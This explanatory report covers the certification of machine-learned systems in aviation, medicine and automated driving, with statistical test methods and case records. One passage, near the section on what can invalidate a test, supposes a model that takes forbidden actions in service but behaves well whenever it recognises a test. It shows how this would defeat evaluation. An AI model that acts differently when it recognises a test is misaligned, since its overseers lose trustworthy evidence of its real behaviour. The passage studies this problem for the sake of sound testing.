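Simulation is still a good way to find failures. When a network fails in a realistic simulated scene, engineers can investigate the failure even if the simulator doesn't match how often such scenes occur in the real world.

### A 2026 proposal for statistical certification

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems mainly by statistical tests. An authority first decides publicly what failure probability is acceptable and which disturbances the system must withstand. A developer or independent laboratory then tests the system against these limits. The testers do not need to see inside the network, and anyone can repeat the test.

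For the measurement, Levy and Perl use an existing method called RoMA. Suppose a network detects pedestrians. The testers take an image that it classifies correctly, make 1,000 copies with small random disturbances, and for each copy record the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and if necessary transform them so that they do. If the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the car fails to brake when the score exceeds 0.50, the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. A normally distributed score would exceed that about once in a billion times. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many images in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

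On small collision avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger problems. In an experiment that gave language models text with typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution. The estimates were still close to the true values, for example 94.44 per cent against 94.61 per cent, but the method's formal guarantee does not hold without a normal distribution.

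These errors are far too large for a claim of one in a billion, though they would be acceptable for many purposes. In the pedestrian example, no score came near 0.50, so the estimate depends entirely on the bell curve keeping the same shape far beyond the data. If 1 disturbance in 10,000, such as glare across the pedestrian's outline, makes the network miss the person, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 copies will include it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow weakness of this kind could lead to a false certificate.

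Sampling error is a further problem. Levy and Perl calculate its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. To reduce the margin to 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The method also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so its result leaves out the pedestrians that the network misses even in undisturbed images.

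Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which they divide among glare, lens damage and sensor noise. They describe the steps but report no measured failure rate, and they call for validation on a real system. Their demand that authorities state an acceptable failure rate before the test is useful in itself, because it prevents a developer from choosing a threshold to suit the results. But RoMA measures failures per disturbed image, so someone still has to convert its results to failures per hour to compare them with the target.

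### From a system target to errors per image

A network that processes ten images a second and gets 1 in 10 wrong makes 3,600 mistakes an hour. These mistakes may be harmless if the system needs only some of the images to recognise an object. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how to derive a requirement on the network from a safety target, using a version of Dmitriev and colleagues' runway sign reader that warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign.

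The assessors classify a faulty warning as a minor failure condition, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. They allocate 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of this allowance to signs that the network misses. A flight passes two signs on average, so the system may miss each sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

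P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The target allows *p* to be as high as about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1 the system misses about 1 sign in 20,000, so a network with a 10 per cent error rate seems to meet the target easily.

But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, within a few seconds. Suppose that on 1 approach in 100 the sun is behind the sign and the network misses 60 per cent of the images, while on all other approaches it misses about 9.5 per cent. It still misses 10 per cent overall. When the sun is behind the sign, it misses 7 or more of the 12 images about two times in three, so the system misses 0.01 × 0.665 = 0.67 per cent of all signs from these approaches alone.

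| How the misses occur | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| More often on 1 approach in 100 | 10% | 1 in 150 |
| On all 12 images of a sign or on none | 10% | 1 in 10 |

If the sun is behind 1 sign in 100, the system misses 33 times as many signs as the target allows. The network's misses on any two images of the same sign have a correlation of only about 0.03, which a team could easily overlook.

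Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and states that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. Developers would have to test the requirement on whole signs too, because a test of single images gives 10 per cent in all three rows. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 sign in 5,000, they need 3/0.0002 = 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign. A system that missed only 1 sign in 20,000 would still have about an even chance of missing at least one in such a test.

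A minor failure condition is the easiest case. If the same system had to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ for each sign, the developers would need 3 billion approaches.

### What can invalidate a test

All these calculations assume that each kind of input occurs as often in testing as it will in service. Suppose an aircraft system runs for 300,000 hours without a failure, and it snows 1 per cent of that time. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the test includes only 3,000 hours of snow, so the limit for snow is 10⁻³ per hour. If the airline moves the aircraft to an airport where it snows 20 per cent of the time, the overall limit rises 20-fold, to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

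The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Retraining changes the weights, so the developers have to start counting again unless they can show that the old results still apply. A company that runs 100 copies and retrains every three months collects about 219,000 hours on each version, so one version's record can never support a limit below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Zhao and colleagues extend their method so that engineers can use the earlier record, but they must justify some belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. A conventional safety monitor can help with this if it prevents most accidents whichever version is running.

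Test results could fail to predict how a large language model behaves in service, even when its weights stay frozen. Its answers may depend on small details of a request that testers consider unimportant. Levy and Perl cite 2025 research in which leading models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after minor changes in wording or format. If behaviour depends on such details, it could also depend on features that distinguish a test from ordinary use, such as an unusually tidy request or an invented company name, though the research does not show that the models recognised a test.

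Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 9 tests in 10. The developers run 3,000 tests, see no forbidden action and conclude that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Only the 300 tests that the model did not recognise are evidence about its behaviour in service, so the developers can conclude only that the rate is below 1 per cent. The model has about a three in four chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it recognised every test, the developers could run a million more and learn nothing about real use. To estimate the rate in service, they would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real tasks or count the model's failures in service.

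## What approvals of learned systems have shown so far

Authorities have approved some learned systems that are now in daily use, and the records of these systems give some idea of whether compliance leads to safety. Most of the data comes from medicine and driverless cars. Aviation has few learned components in service, but it has decades of experience with conventional software that met a strict standard.

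### The accident record of aircraft software

Supporters of DO-178 often claim that investigators have never traced a fatal airliner crash to code that failed to meet its requirements. That claim does not cover crashes involving software that met wrong or incomplete requirements.

Two reports by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau describe such incidents. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth because a computer used readings from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. Nobody was hurt. The Bureau found that the developers had tested the software against its original requirements, which did not include this combination of faults.

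On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly dived twice, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers. A faulty unit had sent brief false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. After a false reading, the flight control computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next one, so a second false reading 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on aircraft with this design.

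One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the 10⁻⁷ that the rules allow for hazardous failure conditions. But with only one event, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so even this long record is slightly too short to show that the design meets the requirement.

The record for all airliners is longer but still hard to interpret. If they had flown a billion hours without a crash from faulty code, the 3/*t* rule would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ such crashes per hour. That would not show how much DO-178 contributed, because the aircraft also had trained crews, backup systems and manufacturers that corrected faults after incidents, and no similar fleet has flown with software developed less strictly.

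### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software appears to have worked as Boeing specified.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to moving the tailplane by 0.6 degrees. It later extended the function to low speeds, where the tailplane has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only a major failure condition, because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract it within seconds.

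The assumption was wrong. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how these would affect the pilots' response. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012, years before the first crash, had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

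Software in a separate part of the aircraft did fail to meet its requirements. An alert should have warned pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing found the mistake in 2017 and postponed the correction. This mistake did not push the nose down, so the claim about DO-178 may still hold in its narrow form.

The crashes matter for learned components because this kind of mistake is harder to find in a neural network. Boeing's documents contained the 2.5-degree limit and the assumption about pilots, so a reviewer could read them. Part of a trained network's specification is in its training data, where a wrong assumption may appear only as missing images.

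### A neural network that warns of runway overruns

The clearest approval of a learned component in an aircraft comes from Brazil. On 29 December 2025 its civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI, an extra rule for a product with features that the existing rules don't cover. ANAC issued it in connection with the approval of a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) for an Embraer aircraft. The system uses frozen neural networks and can only warn the pilots, not move the controls.

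Such a system compares the remaining runway with the distance the aircraft needs to stop. At speed *v* and constant deceleration *a*, that distance is *v*²/2*a*. Suppose 1,700 metres of runway remain after touchdown.

| Situation | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Warning needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing, dry runway | 70 | 2.0 | 1,225 m | no |
| Fast landing, dry runway | 75 | 2.0 | 1,406 m | no |
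| Normal landing, wet runway | 70 | 1.5 | 1,633 m | no |
| Fast landing, wet runway | 75 | 1.5 | 1,875 m | **yes** |

The extra speed and the water would together cause an overrun, though neither would alone. Crews can easily miss such a combination because each factor looks minor, as de Vries (2026) points out in *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*. A real system must also account for factors such as the aircraft's weight and flap setting, according to Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*.

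ANAC states that Embraer chose multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks described earlier, because they calculate quickly and need little memory. This suggests that the networks approximate a slower performance calculation. If so, Embraer chose one of the easiest cases for certification, because engineers can check the networks against the original calculation, much as they check a collision avoidance network against its table. In the last row of the table, for example, a network that underestimated the distance by 100 metres would still give the warning, but one that underestimated it by 200 metres would not.

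In July 2026 EASA certified Embraer's ROAAS for the E-Jet E2 airliners. Embraer's chief technology officer said the system met a European mandate on time, according to Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026). *An Embedded Decision Support System for Runway Safety and Excursion Avoidance* (2024) explains that EASA's specifications require an overrun warning system on new large aircraft.

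EASA probably certified the same networks that ANAC described, but this is uncertain because ANAC did not name the aircraft and the reports of EASA's decision refer only to algorithms that Embraer developed. Donald (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, calls them "predictive algorithms", which could mean a neural network or an ordinary formula. The dates also differ slightly, since Air Data News places ANAC's certification of the E2 system in 2026. ANAC may have settled the special condition in December and certified the system some months later.

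A runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) doesn't need a neural network. Well before ANAC announced its rule for AI, three authorities approved an Embraer business jet with such a system, as reported in Aviation News' *Embraer's new, enhanced Phenom 300E receives ANAC, EASA and FAA approval*. The approval of a ROAAS is therefore evidence about learned components only if the authority or the maker confirms that the system contains one. ANAC confirmed that its Embraer system does, but its announcement gives no assurance level, error rate or account of the tests.

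### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

For years, the industry expected the first approved learned system to be a camera system. PilotEye, which the avionics maker Avidyne developed with Daedalean, looks for other aircraft, drones and birds and warns the pilot. Daedalean's version for helicopters is Ailumina Vista. Both have to recognise objects in images, so their developers have no exact formula to check the results against.

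Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the project at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a certification review item, according to Daedalean's timeline. In these documents, an authority sets out a difficult question about a particular project and how the applicant may resolve it. The documents let the work proceed but do not approve the product.

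The expected date of approval then moved several times. Avidyne told Aerospace Testing International that it was aiming for certification "this year", but warned that the system's novelty put the date at risk. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency's framework would allow a first approval in 2025, according to Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which relies largely on Daedalean's account, gave the end of 2025 as the date for approving both products at Level C. Soudain later mentioned early 2026 for a traffic-detection system, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

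The authorities normally review software in four stages: plans, development, verification and the final product. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reports that in 2025 PilotEye had passed the first two and was due to start the third that summer. The authorities had therefore reviewed how Daedalean planned and developed the system, but had not finished judging the evidence that it works.

In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean, and ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) quotes its founder on plans to use the technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones as well as in civil aviation. By early October 2026, neither authority appears to have announced an approval of PilotEye or Ailumina Vista. Ryan, who reported on EASA's AI conference that September, mentions none.

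| System | What it does | What the authorities have done | Confirmed approval of a learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer ROAAS, as ANAC describes it | Warns of a runway overrun | Special condition and approval in Brazil | Yes, for an unnamed aircraft |
| Embraer ROAAS on the E2 | Warns of a runway overrun | Certification by ANAC and EASA | Probably, but the reports mention no network |
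| PilotEye | Warns of other traffic | Issue paper, review item and two audits | No |
| Ailumina Vista | Warns of other traffic | Review in progress at Level C | No |

Company statements can make this record look better than it is. Daedalean's chief executive said in a 2025 interview with Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities. That may well be true, but an authority can accept a method and still find that a product does not satisfy it. SourceHere, which markets Ailumina Vista, reports more than 1,200 hours of test flights. Even with no failures, those hours would support an upper limit of only about 2.5 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, which is 250 times the rate allowed for major failure conditions.

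Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA expected overrun warnings might be approved first and traffic detection afterwards, and that order turned out to be right. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* reports that EASA's reason for a special condition on learned components was a proposal, received in recent certification projects, to embed a network trained by deep learning. The proposal does not show that such a network was approved, and approvals of one or two warning systems provide no evidence about networks that control an aircraft.

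### How the FDA clears learned medical devices

Medicine has many more cases. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. The great majority reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. New kinds of device at low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

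Equivalence to a predicate is a modest standard because small losses can accumulate over generations of devices. Suppose a device detects 95 per cent of brain bleeds, and each new generation can be one percentage point worse than its predicate without the tests showing a clear difference. After five generations, the newest device could detect only 90 per cent, even though reviewers found every step acceptable. Reviewers could prevent this by also requiring each device to meet a fixed minimum.

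Makers often support a clearance with retrospective studies, which test the device on stored scans for which doctors already know the answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices and found that 126 relied only on such studies. These studies measure how well a network reads the scans, but not how doctors use its output.

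Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, searched for published clinical evidence on 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. They found none for 226, or 43 per cent, and randomised trials for only 22. The makers may have given the FDA evidence that they never published, so the missing studies do not prove that the devices are poor. But hospitals and outside researchers cannot check that evidence.

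### What recalls reveal

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-authorised AI devices against the agency's recall records. Sixty of them, or 6.3 per cent, had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

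The study only observed which devices makers recalled, so it does not establish that missing validation leads to recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices and accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that these companies may have been under pressure to launch early. These companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for finding faults, which would lead to more recalls even if their devices were no worse. A recall can also concern an ordinary programming error or a part of the scanner unrelated to the network.

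The 6.3 per cent is not a failure rate either, because a device cleared in 2015 has had ten years in which to be recalled, while one cleared in 2024 has had hardly any. More importantly, a list of recalls omits the number of patients, so it doesn't distinguish ten wrong readings in a thousand scans from the much less serious ten in a million. If a network and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the network's error will also probably go unreported.

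A randomised trial avoids several of these problems. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44 per cent. This is good evidence about one system in one screening programme, but it came from the trial rather than the system's regulatory approval, and it does not extend to other cleared devices.

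### Updating a device within approved limits

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For a network that improves with more data, this could mean a new application after every retraining. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

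Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a change plan lists the changes the maker intends, sets out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. For instance, a network that finds brain bleeds could learn to read images from a new scanner, but it could not start diagnosing tumours under the same plan.

Suppose the plan for the brain-bleed device requires a test on 400 new scans with bleeds. The maker may release an update only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is at least 90 per cent.

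| Version | Bleeds detected | Detection rate | Lower end of interval | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 376 of 400 | 94% | 91.7% | Release it |
| B | 368 of 400 | 92% | 89.3% | Keep the old version |

Version B detected more than 90 per cent of the bleeds in the test, but its true detection rate is still too uncertain. The plan should also require new scans for each attempt, because a maker that keeps reusing the same 400 may find a version that does well on those scans only by chance.

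Such a plan could be useful in aviation, where developers have to verify each new set of weights as a new version. They would not have to apply for approval each time, but they would still have to repeat the tests. The plan also depends on someone predicting which changes are safe. If the new scanner produces a kind of image that the test scans do not include, the updated system can satisfy the plan and still miss more bleeds in the hospital.

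### Approval of automated driving

In Europe and many other countries, a national authority approves automated driving by checking each vehicle type against common United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres an hour, and amendments later allowed up to 130. Germany's motor transport authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under this regulation in December 2021.

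Regulation 157 has some requirements that a tester can apply without knowing whether the car uses a neural network. For example, another car may cut in ahead at a lower speed. If its sideways movement was visible early enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 metres per second squared is the assumed braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, with the other car moving at 30, *v* is 8.3. The limit is then 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 metres. A car that collides when the gap was 10 metres fails the test, but a collision from a gap of 7 metres does not breach this requirement.

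Track tests can show whether the car brakes in time for the vehicles used in the test. The engineers still have to show that it would recognise an unusual trailer or a car in heavy spray. Regulation 157 therefore also requires an audit of the maker's safety work, and the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles add requirements for a safety management system and in-service reporting. As adopted, those rules limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

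In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body for a decision that June. The draft combines a safety argument with audits, tests and in-service monitoring. This approach resembles UL 4600's, but it would be part of type approval.

The United States has no federal type approval. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but include no driving test for software. California issues permits for testing and for operating driverless cars. A permit lets a company operate under stated conditions, and the state can suspend it, but it does not certify that the driving software meets an assurance level.

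Car makers and their suppliers also advertise certificates for individual parts. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has certified the operating system QNX OS for Safety to ASIL D. This is useful evidence that the operating system runs other programs reliably, but it does not cover those programs. A perception network on this system could run on time and still fail to detect cyclists. Certificates for chips and development processes have similar limits because they cover only the computer or the maker's way of working, so the driving function has to be assessed separately.

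### Crash rates and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the most detailed published record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have on the same kinds of road. The researchers worked for Waymo, but they used public crash reports and published their method.

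Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compares claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected for human drivers in the same areas.

| Claims for | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
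|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The last column treats the human figure as exact. Even the lower end of each range is a large improvement, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The choice of human baseline could still matter. Taxis avoid some roads and weather, and people do not report every minor crash to the police. According to a 2023 estimate by the US road safety regulator, police records miss about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Ignoring these missing crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are, while comparing motorway miles with city miles would do the same for the automated cars.

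Deaths are much rarer than insurance claims. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of US drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A large taxi fleet can drive that far, but its operator will probably change the software many times before it does.

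A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because the vehicles sometimes drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases. None caused an injury, so a crash rate could not have revealed the problem.

The case of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, shows that a permit does not guarantee safety. In 2023 the company published a comparison in which its cars had fewer collisions than human taxi drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres.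 Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash.

Requiring a car to move out of traffic after a minor collision is sensible unless a person is under the car. As with MCAS, the danger came from a planned response used in the wrong situation. A million miles were too few to reveal such a rare case, and the company had chosen which results to publish. Since 2021, the US regulator has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, which makes it harder to leave out bad results, but outsiders still depend on operators for the number of miles driven.

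### Measuring the effect of approval

To measure whether certification itself makes systems safer, researchers would need to compare two similar groups of systems, one developed under the rules and one without them. Such an experiment is unlikely in aviation because it would mean fitting uncertified networks to airliners. Existing approved and unapproved systems also differ in ways that could affect safety, since careful companies may be more likely to apply and authorities begin with functions that can do little harm.

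Even the simpler question of whether an approved warning system prevents accidents can take too long to answer. Suppose one landing in a million overruns the runway and Embraer's ROAAS prevents half of these overruns. Researchers would need roughly 46 million landings with the system and as many without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 200 aircraft in each group, each making 2,000 landings a year, the study would take about 115 years.

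An airline can learn more quickly from landings that end safely. Flight recorders store each aircraft's speed, braking and position, so engineers can calculate how much runway it needed and compare that with the system's prediction. The same 200 aircraft would provide 400,000 comparisons a year. Few would come from fast landings on wet runways, where the warning matters most, but engineers could count those landings and measure the errors.
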